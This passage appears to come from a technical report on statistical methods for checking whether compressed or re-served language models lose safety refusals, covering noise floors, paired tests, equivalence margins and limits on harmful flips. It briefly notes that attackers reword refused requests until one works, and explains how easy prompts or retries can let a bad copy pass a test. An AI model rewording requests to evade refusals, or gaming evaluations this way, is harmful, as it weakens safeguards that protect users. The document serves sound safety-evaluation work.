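The noise floor differs between builds, where a *build* is a model in a particular number format. The smallest 8-bit effect on Clef-flash was 21 flips, all probably from quantization, because that build ran in llama.cpp, where restarting the 16-bit version changed nothing. Restarting the 4-bit build caused 20 flips, so comparing the 8-bit effect with that floor would make it look like noise.

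One repeat may not be enough to measure the noise floor. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started Clef's 4-bit build a third time, that run differed from the second on 4 decisions and from the first on 22. Compared with the original model, the three runs flipped 137, 139 and 137 decisions. The number of flips was stable even though the flipped decisions were not all the same, so a single run can give a good estimate of the flip rate without reliably showing which decisions flip.

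On the full test of 31,275 questions, storing Clef at 4 bits in the Q4_K_M format lowered the number of right answers by a net six but flipped 1,000 decisions. Of these, 436 got worse, 430 got better and 134 went from one wrong answer to another. Changing only the program flipped at most 156 decisions on the same questions, so noise of that kind can't explain most of the 1,000 flips.

Both models belong to one family, ran on one machine, and chose among fixed answers instead of writing refusals. A small difference has many more chances to grow in a written response, which may be why repeated runs flipped up to 4.3% of refusal verdicts in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*.

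KL divergence also has a noise floor. Lu and Ni (2026), in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, changed only the order of additions in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured a divergence of 0.17 to 0.22 nats over 768-token texts, or about 0.0003 nats per token. Felicio's median for 8-bit rounding was only three to four times that, so part of a very small published divergence may come from the server.

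### Batching and refusals

Only a few studies have directly measured how hardware noise affects refusals. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, May 2026) combined four experiments on whether batching changes refusals. In three small models, changing the batch size flipped 0.51% of labels on safety prompts and 0.14% on ordinary questions, which suggested that refusals were especially fragile.

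A reviewer read 63 candidate flips and found that only 17 were real. In the rest, the automatic scoring had mistaken a difference such as a reworded refusal for a change of decision. The corrected flip rate was about 0.16%, but it relies on one person's judgement and leaves out any real flips that the scoring missed.

Refusals also no longer seemed weaker in a larger test of 15 models, where safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as labels on ordinary questions. The flip rate on safety prompts ranged from 0 to 2.39% across models, with 159 flips towards refusal and 81 towards compliance. The best predictor of a model's safety flip rate was how often its text changed at all (correlation 0.91).

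A further experiment varied which other requests shared the batch. It found no overall effect, but it could have missed one smaller than 4.7 percentage points. Of the 31 flips that occurred, 28 were in the unsafe direction. However, 31 is a very small sample, and Kadadekar could confirm only 22% of the time that the requests had shared a batch.

In the last experiment, Kadadekar tested whether the order of the arithmetic caused the flips by rerunning 55 candidates on vLLM. Under normal settings, 22 of them flipped again. With *batch-invariant* computation, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, none flipped and no text changed. This is strong evidence that the order of the arithmetic caused those flips, at least for three small models on one type of graphics card.

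Batch invariance slows serving. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% in SGLang, another program for serving models. Lu and Ni measured vLLM's version at 55% of normal speed with 32 requests at once. A developer can accept that slowdown during a test to find out whether the new weights caused a flip. But if the public service will run without batch invariance, the noise will still affect users, so the developer should also test the service as it will run.

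### How to confirm a flip

These findings suggest a procedure for comparing a changed model with its reference model.

1. **Hold the conditions fixed.** Run both models in the same program with the same instructions, temperature and batch settings. Turn off the reuse of earlier results and record which calculation routines ran.
2. **Repeat the reference model.** Restart the server between runs. If the model samples its answers, collect several responses to each prompt and estimate its probability of compliance.
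3. **Measure the floor for each build.** Repeat the changed model in the same way, because its floor can be higher or lower than the reference model's. Blagojevich and Sunderland advise more than one repeat and reporting the largest difference between any two runs, which is more cautious than the average.
4. **Repeat the candidates with fresh responses.** The responses that first revealed a flip can't also confirm it. Suppose both models comply with each of 1,000 prompts 10% of the time. About 90 prompts will look like lost refusals in the first comparison, but only about 8 of those will look that way again.
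5. **Review the candidates by hand.** Repeats expose a judge's random errors, but not the errors it makes every time one model words a refusal in its own way. The reviewers shouldn't know which model wrote which response, and at least two of them should label each one. They should also read a random sample of prompts that did not appear to flip, to estimate how many flips the judge missed.
6. **Report the excess.** Give the flips in each direction, the floor and the difference between them. For Clef-flash at 8 bits (FP8), quantization flipped 51 decisions and a restart flipped 5, an excess of 46, or 1.9% of the 2,400.

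The excess is a rate, so it doesn't identify which 46 decisions changed because of quantization. A reviewer who needs to know about a particular request has to rely on the repeated responses to it. If the request is dangerous and both models sometimes comply with it, the developer has a problem whether or not the decision flipped.

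## Testing whether the average change is small enough

After separating real flips from noise, a developer still has to judge whether the average change is small enough. A test set is a sample of the requests a model will receive, so a refusal rate that looks unchanged on 1,000 prompts might be a percentage point or two lower in actual use. Statistical tests can show how large a net change is consistent with the data. They don't show how many individual decisions flipped, and the invented copy from the worked example passes one of these tests even though it lost 30 refusals.

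### Why to compare the models in pairs

The developer should give both models the same prompts and compare their decisions prompt by prompt. If the models received different prompts, one might look safer only because its prompts were easier to refuse.

The benefit appears in the *standard error*, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. When two models have the same refusal rate *p* on *n* prompts, the standard error of the net change is:

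- compared in pairs: √(flip rate / *n*)
- compared as separate samples: √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Two unrelated models have a flip rate of 2*p*(1 − *p*), so pairing reduces the standard error whenever the models agree more often than chance. In the worked example, the standard error falls from 0.97 to 0.77 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction because it requires no extra runs.

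Pairing often reduces the required sample size more on benchmarks. Singh calculates that, at the median flip rate in his record of compressed models, a paired test needs about a quarter as many questions as an unpaired one. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15.

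These formulas assume that the prompts are independent. Ten rewordings of one request provide less information than ten different requests, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all the rewordings of a question as one unit. Treating related prompts as independent can make a test look more precise than it is. On a large exam benchmark, Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were too small for the test to detect reliably. Allowing for similarities among questions on the same subject raised that number to six.

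Both models must also be scored with the same rule. Singh scored one set of answers from an unchanged model using two rules supplied with the same mathematics test. Accuracy was 23.2% under one rule and 56.6% under the other.

### McNemar's test

The standard test for paired yes-or-no results, published by the statistician Quinn McNemar in 1947, uses only the prompts on which the two models differ. If there is no net change, each flip is equally likely to go either way, so about half of the flips should be lost refusals. The *p-value* is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if there is no net change.

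In the worked example, 30 of the 60 flips are lost refusals and 30 are gained refusals. The split is even, so *p* = 1, which is correct because there is no evidence of a net change. But *p* would also be 1 with one flip in each direction, or with 300 in each direction. If 39 refusals were lost and 21 gained, there would still be 60 flips, but *p* would be about 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

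Weidener and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare versions of Claude Opus. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, three decisions changed in each direction, which gave no sign of a net change. Between versions 4.6 and 4.7, 23 majority decisions changed, and all of them became refusals. If the two directions were equally likely, all 23 would go the same way only about once in four million tries.

The method used to calculate the p-value can matter in close cases. In Kotawala's example, two models' scores on a test of 10,042 questions differ by 0.46 points. An approximate formula gives *p* = 0.049 and the exact calculation gives 0.054. According to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, the exact version is noticeably less likely to detect a real difference than the approximate one.

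### Testing only for damage

A developer who compresses a model mostly wants to know whether compression made it worse. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) therefore use a one-sided McNemar's test in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. They take the answers that switched between right and wrong and calculate the share that went from right to wrong. If this share is reliably above one half, accuracy has fallen.

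They tested several models on six sets of benchmark tasks, with 25,282 questions in all for the smaller Llama model and 20,282 for the larger one. The table gives five of their results, with p-values calculated from all questions pooled.

| Model and change | Change in accuracy | Answers flipped | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, run again unchanged | +0.02 points | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit (FP8) | +0.04 points | 8.7% | 0.60 |
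| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit cache and attention | −0.79 points | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit weights | −1.73 points | 12.6% | below 0.00001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit cache and attention | −0.29 points | 4.2% | 0.025 |

The test detected a loss of only 0.29 points, which a developer might easily have dismissed as noise. Kübler and colleagues also use the two 8-bit versions of the smaller Llama to argue against judging models by their flip rate. Both flipped about 9% of answers, but only one became less accurate.

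The argument holds for average accuracy. But the reported figures imply that the version that passed, with no loss of average accuracy, got about 1,100 questions wrong that the original had got right, compared with about 1,240 for the version that failed. A user who relied on particular answers would have been affected almost as badly by the version that passed as by the one that failed.

Kübler and colleagues also object that flips occur even when nobody changes the model, so there is no natural flip rate to test against. This is a good reason not to test for zero flips, but a developer can compare the flip rate with a measured noise floor or with a limit set in advance.

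Pooling can hide a loss on a single task. Kübler and colleagues therefore add one test based on the most significant drop on any single task and another that combines the p-values of all the tasks. For a version of the smaller Llama with 8-bit weights, the pooled test detected no significant drop (*p* = 0.21), but both additional tests gave a p-value of about 0.01. The researchers flag a model if any of the three tests is significant, which could raise the rate of false alarms from 5% to as much as 15%.

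### Three different questions

A test may fail to detect a large difference. Suppose a developer uses only 100 prompts, and the copy loses five refusals and gains one. Its refusal rate has fallen by four percentage points, but the one-sided test gives *p* = 0.11, so the drop is not statistically significant. Treating this result as proof of safety rewards developers for using small tests, which are less likely to detect a real drop.

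To show that a change is small, the developer first has to declare a *tolerance*, the largest net change that would be acceptable. Statisticians call it the equivalence or non-inferiority margin. There are then three separate questions:

- **Difference:** Is there any net change? McNemar's test addresses this.
- **Equivalence:** Is the net change smaller than the tolerance in both directions?
- **Non-inferiority:** Is the new model worse by less than the tolerance? It may be better by any amount.

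*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual method for the second question, called *two one-sided tests*. One test is used to rule out a fall as large as the tolerance, and the other to rule out an equally large rise. If each has a 5% risk of error, passing both is the same as having a 90% confidence interval entirely within the tolerance. To show non-inferiority, the developer needs only the test for a change in the harmful direction.

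Because difference and equivalence are separate questions, there are four possible outcomes. These invented results are for 1,000 harmful prompts and a tolerance of two points:

| Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Net change | 90% interval | Difference shown? | Equivalence shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | −1.3 to +1.3 | No | Yes |
| 15 | 5 | −1.0 | −1.7 to −0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 50 | 20 | −3.0 | −4.4 to −1.6 | Yes | No |
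| 80 | 70 | −1.0 | −3.0 to +1.0 | No | No |

The first row is the worked example, which passes. In the second row, the copy is reliably worse, but by an amount the developer has declared acceptable. In the last row, so many decisions flip that 1,000 prompts can't show whether the copy is worse or whether the change is acceptably small. Mixtral with a 4-bit cache has the same problem. With about 80 flips among 520 AdvBench requests, the 90% interval extends roughly 2.8 points in each direction, so its equal refusal rates don't establish equivalence within two points.

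If the copy instead lost 20 refusals and gained 60, it would fail the equivalence test but pass the non-inferiority test, because extra refusals on harmful prompts are not a loss. They are a loss on safe prompts, so a developer should test safe and harmful prompts separately.

#### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance largely determines the result, so developers have to choose it before they see the data. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) bases it on the smallest difference that matters in practice or a previously stated limit, and uses two points for accuracy. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares how well models solve puzzles in English and Korean, allows ten points. All 12 models in its main analysis passed the equivalence test, although McNemar's test found differences of up to 4.8 points in four of them.

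A tolerance that works for puzzles may be far too large for dangerous requests. If a service receives a million dangerous requests, a fall of two percentage points in the refusal rate means it complies with 20,000 more of them.

### How many prompts a test needs

Singh gives a formula for planning a test when the true net change is zero:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × flip rate / tolerance²

The number 1.645 keeps the risk of wrongly ruling out a change as large as the tolerance at 5%. The number 0.842 gives an 80% chance of ruling it out when there is really no net change. With a flip rate of 6% and a tolerance of two points:

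*n* = 6.18 × 0.06 / 0.02² ≈ 928 prompts

Singh presents 928 prompts as the number needed to test for equivalence, but that number gives an 80% chance of passing only for non-inferiority. An equivalence test has to rule out changes in both directions, and 928 prompts give it about a 60% chance of passing. To raise that chance to 80%, the formula in Lakens uses 1.282 instead of 0.842, which increases the requirement to 1,285 prompts.

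| Flip rate | Non-inferiority, 1 point | Non-inferiority, 2 points | Non-inferiority, 3 points | Equivalence, 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,237 | 310 | 138 | 429 |
| 6% | 3,710 | 928 | 413 | 1,285 |
| 12% | 7,420 | 1,855 | 825 | 2,570 |

Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of prompts needed. More flips also require more prompts, because each flip could have gone the other way. If 60 of 1,000 prompts flip, chance typically shifts the net change by about 8 prompts. If 150 flip, the shift is about 12, which makes a change of 20 much harder to rule out.

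The number of questions needed depends on the flip rate, not directly on how hard the questions are. For a two-point tolerance, Singh gives 2,164 questions for MMLU and 749 for GPQA, a harder science test. The median flip rate in his record was 14.0% on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA.

All these numbers assume that the true net change is zero. If the refusal rate has really fallen, the test has to distinguish that fall from the tolerance, so the gap between them replaces the tolerance in the formula. For a flip rate of 6% and a tolerance of two points, a non-inferiority test needs:

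| True fall in the refusal rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 928 |
| 0.5 points | about 1,650 |
| 1 point | about 3,700 |
| 1.5 points | about 14,800 |
| 1.9 points | about 370,000 |

The number of prompts needed grows without limit as the true fall approaches two points. If the true fall is exactly two points, the copy has a 5% chance of passing, however many prompts the developer uses. A developer who expects a small loss should therefore plan for more than 928 prompts.

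### What published claims of equivalence report

Singh also checked whether developers use such tests when they call a compressed model nearly lossless. He collected 17 claims from research papers, official model pages and software vendors' documentation, and excluded one because its recorded quotation was not in the source.

None of the remaining 16 sources stated a tolerance in advance. Ten described the loss only in words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a measured result, such as the percentage of the original accuracy that the compressed model kept. None released the question-by-question results behind its claim, although three released them for other tests.

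Singh could not assess five of the claims numerically. Four sources left out information such as the number of questions or the original model's score, and one used a graded measure that doesn't fit a right-or-wrong test. Ten of the other 11 evaluations were large enough for a tolerance of two points, and would still be under the stricter formula, since each could detect a difference of one point or less. The eleventh used 1,838 questions, fewer than the 2,010 that Singh's formula required, but a slightly lower flip rate would have made it large enough.

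The main problem was therefore missing information rather than small tests. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false. None of the sources reported a flip rate, so he had to estimate each one from his own record.

Many of the tests in that record were smaller. In about 71% of its comparisons, the data showed neither a difference nor equivalence within two points.

Medical researchers have also mistaken a failure to find a difference for proof that there is none. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* describes a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test for a difference had found none. Only 23% used a suitable test with a tolerance set in advance.

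### When the better method depends on the sample

A test result applies only to the compressed copy that the developer tested. Another copy made by the same method may behave differently, as Singh's comparison of the 4-bit methods GPTQ and AWQ shows. The comparison covered eight cases, with four models each tested on exam questions and mathematical word problems.

In five of the eight, the higher-scoring method depended on which of five text samples Singh used to tune the compression. For example, GPTQ's accuracy on exam questions varied by 4.0 points across samples for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, while the average gap between the methods was 1.7 points.

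A reversal between samples is weak evidence by itself. If two methods were equally good and chance decided each comparison, five samples would produce at least one reversal about 94% of the time. The exam results are more convincing because the scores varied across samples by 5.5 to 17.5 times the standard error, far more than the choice of questions could explain. The word problem results are less conclusive because Singh used only 1,000 problems, and his formula required 2,730 for the comparison with the fewest flips.

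Averaging over the five samples made the order more stable in most cases. But an operator usually runs a single copy, so the developer should test that copy and repeat the test after compressing the model again.

### Passing the test with many harmful flips

An equivalence test limits the net change but not the number of harmful flips. A high flip rate makes the test harder to pass, but a developer can offset this by testing more prompts. Suppose a copy loses 750 refusals and gains 750 on 10,000 harmful prompts. The 90% interval for the net change extends about 0.6 percentage points on either side of zero, so the copy passes even with a tolerance of one point.

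Easy prompts can also help a copy pass. With a tolerance of one point, the copy in the worked example fails because its interval extends 1.3 points in each direction. If the developer adds 1,000 prompts that both models always refuse, the interval shrinks to about 0.6 points in each direction and the copy passes, even though it still complies with the same 30 requests that the reference model refused.

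Kübler and colleagues instead recommend removing questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original model ten times with random sampling and dropped the questions on which its result never changed. This removed almost half of a large exam benchmark and saved computing time, while keeping 86% of the answers that flipped in a 4-bit version.

The missing 14% could matter for safety tests. The original model had been consistently right or consistently wrong on those questions, so the same shortcut could remove dangerous requests that the reference model always refuses. If the changed model stopped refusing one of those requests, the test would not detect it.

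## Setting a limit for harmful flips

A copy can pass an equivalence test after losing hundreds of refusals, so a developer needs a separate limit on harmful flips. The right limit depends on how much harm each flip can do and how often people send such requests.

### Sorting test cases by severity

The developer first sorts the test cases by how serious a wrong decision would be, and decides which direction of flip is harmful in each group. For a chatbot, the groups might look like this:

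| Group | Example request | Harmful flip |
|---|---|---|
| Critical misuse | How to make a nerve agent | Refusal to compliance |
| Serious misuse | A fake bank email for stealing passwords | Refusal to compliance |
| Minor misuse | Insults about a colleague | Refusal to compliance |
| Emergency | What to do after breathing in a toxic gas | Help to refusal |
| Everyday request | How to stop a frozen program | Help to refusal |
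| Borderline | A request that reviewers would accept either way | Neither |

A group's harmful flip rate is the number of harmful flips divided by the number of cases the reference model decided acceptably. For misuse requests, this is the conditional flip rate.

Which direction of change is harmful can also depend on the details of the case. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) describes 24 situations in which caution stops being safe. In one, a server writes an unusual amount of data to disk, and a scheduled archiving job explains it, so the right choice is to wait. Then a monitor confirms that the cause is ransomware, and waiting becomes harmful. The paper rates nine of the 24 possible mistakes as catastrophic, 14 as high severity and one as medium. A language model that rated them independently also rated all nine as catastrophic, and its other ratings differed from the paper's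 by at most one level. But the catastrophic level includes both injured workers and six-figure financial losses, so harm can still vary widely within a level.

### An upper bound for rare flips

The true rate of harmful flips can be above zero even when a test finds none. If the rate is *u*, the chance of seeing no flips in *n* independent cases is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs 3,000 cases with no harmful flips. Khan and Tiwari apply the same rule when they advise checking a compressed model on new data, where 300 cases with no flips put the rate below about 1%.

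Published bounds can differ slightly because some come from two-sided intervals. For the comparisons with no flips in 2,400 decisions, *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* gives an upper limit of 0.15%, whereas the one-sided bound is 0.12%.

If some cases do flip, a larger number replaces the 3:

| Harmful flips found | Number to divide by *n* | Bound with 3,000 cases | Cases needed for a bound of 0.1% |
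|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 0.26% | 7,800 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 0.35% | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 0.57% | 17,000 |

The developer has to choose the number of cases in advance, because adding cases after each failure until the copy passes gives a bad copy several chances to pass by luck. A good copy can also fail. If its true rate of harmful flips is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without one. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%.

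Common test sets are too small to confirm that a model meets a strict limit. With a simulated 8-bit cache, five of the models that Xu and colleagues tested lost no refusals on AdvBench. Even for a model that originally refused all 520 requests, this only shows that the rate of lost refusals is below about 0.6%. Gemma-2-9B with a 4-bit cache lost one refusal out of about 515, so its rate could be as high as 0.9%.

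These bounds assume independent cases and a judge that finds every harmful flip. If a judge misses 44% of harmful responses, as the HarmBench classifier did in one comparison with human labels, finding no harmful flips in 3,000 cases supports a looser bound of about 0.18%.

### From a flip rate to expected harm

A rate of 0.1% may be negligible for insults and unacceptable for chemical weapons. To compare them, the developer can calculate:

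expected harm = number of requests × harmful flip rate × cost of one harmful flip

In this hypothetical example, a service receives three kinds of misuse request that its reference model refuses. A test has shown only that the flip rate is below 0.1% for each kind. Harm is measured in arbitrary units.

| Group | Requests per year | Cost of one flip | Flips per year at 0.1% | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
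| Minor | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Serious | 50,000 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Critical | 200 | 100,000 | 0.2 | 20,000 |

The critical group has the fewest requests but the most expected harm. The developer can also turn the formula around to find a limit for each group:

limit = acceptable harm / (number of requests × cost of one harmful flip)

If the developer accepts 1,000 units of harm per group, the limits are 0.1% for minor requests, 0.02% for serious ones and 0.005% for critical ones. Showing that a copy meets these limits would take 3,000, 15,000 and 60,000 cases, respectively, with no harmful flips.

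The estimate of harm in this calculation is often little better than a guess. If a critical flip really does ten times as much harm as estimated, the limit should be a tenth as high. The formula also treats one disaster every five years as equal to 20,000 insults a year, and many people would give the disaster more weight. An attacker can also reword a refused request until one version works, so the number of requests has to include these attempts.

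The formula leaves out the harm that new refusals prevent. If a copy loses ten refusals and gains ten on equally dangerous requests, the total harm stays the same, and someone who cares only about the total could limit the net change within each severity group instead. A separate limit on harmful flips makes more sense when reviewers have approved particular decisions or people rely on them. It also helps when the harm varies so much within a group that the new refusals may not make up for the lost ones.

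### Test sets with many borderline prompts

The flip rate in this formula has to be the rate for real requests, because extra borderline prompts in a test make it look higher. In Kadadekar's batching experiments, safety labels assigned by automatic scoring changed in 0.51% of cases in the main test and 1.68% in a smaller test with more of the sensitive prompts.

To estimate the rate in real use, the developer calculates the flip rate for each kind of prompt and weights it by how common that kind is. Suppose a test has 500 borderline and 500 clear-cut prompts, of which 40 and 1 flip harmfully. The overall rate is 4.1%. If only 5% of real requests are borderline, the estimate is:

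0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.59%

The upper bound falls less than the estimate does because clear-cut prompts make up 95% of real requests, but the test has only 500 of them. The weighted bound is about 1.6%, using a 97.5% bound for each kind of prompt so that both hold together with 95% confidence. A developer who wants a low bound on real traffic therefore also needs many clear-cut prompts from the same severity group.

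Even a different mix of ordinary tasks can change the flip rate. Blagojevich and Sunderland's full set of 31,275 questions includes more from some tasks than others. Giving every task equal weight raised the flip rates of their quantized models by a factor of 1.26 to 1.36.

### A zero-flip rule for critical cases

Writing 60,000 independent requests for help with a nerve agent is hard, so for critical cases a developer might keep a fixed list of requests and reject any copy that loses even one refusal. This rule protects the decisions on the list, but it can't show that the rate of harmful flips on other critical requests is below 0.005%.

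The rule also produces false alarms, because some decisions flip even when nobody has changed the model. Kadadekar estimated a flip rate of 0.16% from changes in batch size. At that rate, the chance of at least one spurious flip in 1,000 cases is 1 − 0.9984¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 80%.

| Spurious flip rate | False alarm with 100 cases | False alarm with 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 8% | 55% |
| 0.16% | 15% | 80% |
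| 0.51% | 40% | 99% |

The first row applies if only half of the spurious flips go in the harmful direction. The last row uses the rate that Kadadekar measured before a reviewer removed scoring errors. A developer who applied a zero-flip rule to raw labels would reject almost every copy, including an exact duplicate of the reference model.

Random sampling makes the problem worse. When Larsen ran an unchanged Llama 3.1 model 20 times on each harmful prompt, the label changed at least once for 27% of the prompts, and for 32% with a different judge.

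Repeating the test once removes only some of the false alarms, because the same near-tied prompts tend to flip again. In Kadadekar's rerun, 22 of 55 candidates did. If 40% of spurious flips recur, 1,000 cases at a rate of 0.16% still have about a 47% chance of a false alarm after one repeat. The developer therefore has to collect many new responses from both models, and what to do next depends on the result:

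- **Only the changed model complies.** The flip is real, and the developer rejects the copy.
- **Both models sometimes comply.** The copy may not have caused the problem, but the developer still has to fix it.
- **Neither model complies again.** The first result was probably noise or a labelling error. The developer can keep the copy, but a few refusals don't prove that the risk is gone.

The 3/*n* rule also applies to repeated responses to a single prompt. To show that the changed model complies with a critical request less than 1% of the time, the developer needs about 300 refusals in a row.

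#### Testing many prompts at once

Repeated responses allow a statistical test for each prompt, but 1,000 separate tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would produce up to 50 false alarms on average. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. This works because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

Correcting for the number of prompts tested makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose the reference model refuses a prompt in all 20 tries. If the developer tests only that prompt, five compliant responses in 20 from the changed model are enough to show a difference. If the developer tests 1,000 prompts, the changed model must comply with that prompt at least 12 times in 20. A model that complies 30% of the time has only about a 0.5% chance of doing so.

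Testing in two stages loses less statistical power. The developer first screens all 1,000 prompts, then collects new responses only for the suspicious ones. With 20 suspicious prompts, eight compliant responses out of 20 are enough for a prompt to reach significance. Holm's method, which Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used for their 21 main comparisons, is also slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 21, the next with 5% divided by 20, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

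Whether correcting for multiple tests makes a release safer depends on what the tests have to show. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated a new model that was slightly too bad in one of 32 groups. One rule released the model unless a test detected harm in some group. Correcting for 32 tests made the harm harder to detect, so this rule released the harmful model in 99.7% of trials, compared with 92.7% when there was only one group to test.

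The paper's alternative rule requires the model to pass a non-inferiority test in every group before release. The harmful model passed in only 2.6% of trials. This rule needs no correction for the number of groups, because a model that is unacceptable in one group has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test. But good models fail more often as the number of groups grows, since they have to pass every test.

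A developer who tries several copies and releases any that passes needs to correct for multiple testing. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates without a correction, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. With the correction, at least one passed in 3.0% of trials. For the same reason, a developer who repairs a failed copy needs new test cases or a plan, made in advance, for repeated testing.

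If no update passes, Zhang and colleagues keep the old model. This happened every time in their experiments with images of handwritten digits, because the tests were too small to show that any update was acceptable. Keeping the old model is a safe default only if its failures are tolerable.

### Limits that studies have used

Studies of changed models use much simpler limits. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which measures how software built around a model affects its safety scores, gives the most explicit reason for its limit. It uses two percentage points because its authors think this is the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model.

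| Study | Limit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | Refusal rate falls by 10 points | Label a compressed version as dangerous |
| Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues | 3 points either way | Treat a change in harmful responses as equivalent to none |
| *Safety Under Scaffolding* | 2 points either way | Treat a change in safety scores as equivalent to none |
| Khan and Tiwari | 1% of decisions | Compare ways of shortening a model |

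All of these limits are conventions, and none is based on an estimate of harm. Only Khan and Tiwari's limit applies to individual flips, while the others apply to a net change.

The choice of limit can decide whether a model passes. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 4-bit storage lowered a Qwen model's refusal rate on harmful medical requests from 37.3% to 30.7%. This 6.6-point drop, a net loss of almost 18% of the model's refusals, would pass a 10-point limit but fail a 3-point one.

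A limit can also be so loose that no result could exceed it. Kadadekar tested whether models with different kinds of safety training differ in how often batching flips their refusals, using a margin of three percentage points. But none of the 15 models flipped on more than 2.39% of safety prompts, so no two groups could have differed by three points.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* points out that the same limit means different things for different models. A drop in refusal rate from 98% to 96% doubles the number of harmful requests a model complies with, while a drop from 70% to 68% raises it by only about 7%.

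When the limit is set also matters. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues chose their three-point margin after the first two models had run. Their final test was of a repair that ran all the experts at the start of each response, and they fixed the analysis for it before generating any responses. With the repair, harmful responses still increased by 0.6 to 2.6 points across three models on 889 new requests. All three increases were below three points, but only two of the models passed because the data could not rule out a larger increase for the third.

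Khan and Tiwari also sorted their compressed models into tiers after seeing the results. For a model in the top tier, the upper bound on the share of changed decisions must be at most 1.5%. Khan and Tiwari advise checking any recommended version on new cases.

Some researchers calculate a margin after seeing their results, reporting the smallest one that their data would have satisfied. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this but warns that such a number only rules out larger effects. The number doesn't show that two versions are equivalent, because nobody decided beforehand that a difference of that size was acceptable.

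### Precedents in medicine and regulation

Drug trials offer a way to base a limit on benefits. When researchers test a new drug against an established one, they usually start from how much better the established drug is than no treatment. If the established drug prevents ten deaths per 1,000 patients, a margin that allows ten more deaths with the new drug would let a useless drug pass. Researchers therefore choose a smaller margin, such as five, so that the new drug must keep at least half of the benefit.

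Applied directly to refusals, this method would allow far too many harmful responses. In tests by Qi and colleagues, a Llama 2 model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of requests before safety training and almost none after it. Keeping half of that benefit would let the rate rise by more than 30 percentage points. A developer can use the method to rule out limits that are certainly too loose, but still has to consider how much harm each failure does.

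US rules for medical AI are a closer precedent because they cover updates to an approved product. A company can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop and test them, and assess their effects. The FDA published its final guidance in December 2024 and a newer version in August 2025.

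Once the FDA has approved the plan, the company can make the listed changes without a new application. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that a change needs a new application if it isn't in the plan or can't meet the plan's acceptance criteria. The guidance is not binding, but it is a useful model for a limit on harmful flips because the company sets the criteria for its own product before the update exists, and a regulator reviews them.

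The EU Code of Practice is a weaker precedent. It puts lighter duties on providers of models that are "similarly safe or safer". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they can skip some outside evaluation and don't have to publish summaries of their safety framework and model report. But a compressed model that is no more capable than the original could meet the Code's benchmark condition even if it answers many requests that the original refused. The provider would then have to notice the added risk under the Code's other conditions.

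### One common limit or limits set by use

A common limit would make developers' results easier to compare and would stop a developer from choosing a loose limit to get a copy approved. It would also help developers who can't estimate the expected harm, such as a company that publishes a model's weights and doesn't know how many dangerous requests other people's services will receive.

A single limit would be too strict for some uses or too loose for others. In the hypothetical service, the limit for critical requests was 20 times lower than the one for minor requests. If the developer applied the lower limit to everything, testing would become very expensive, and small risks could block the release of a cheaper or better model. If the developer applied the higher limit to everything, harmful flips on critical requests alone could cause 20,000 units of harm a year.

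The case for setting limits by use is therefore stronger, as long as developers all follow the same rules. They should declare the severity groups and limits before testing, give their reasons, and compare each limit with an upper bound on the rate of harmful flips instead of the observed rate. Someone other than the developer should review the limits, as the FDA does for medical devices.

A shared rule could still work for the most dangerous requests, such as those for help with chemical weapons, because the harm depends little on which service provides the answer. For other requests, a company that publishes a compressed model could report an upper bound on harmful flips for each severity group. Operators could then check that the test prompts resemble the requests they receive and compare the bounds with their own limits.

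## When safety evaluations should report individual cases

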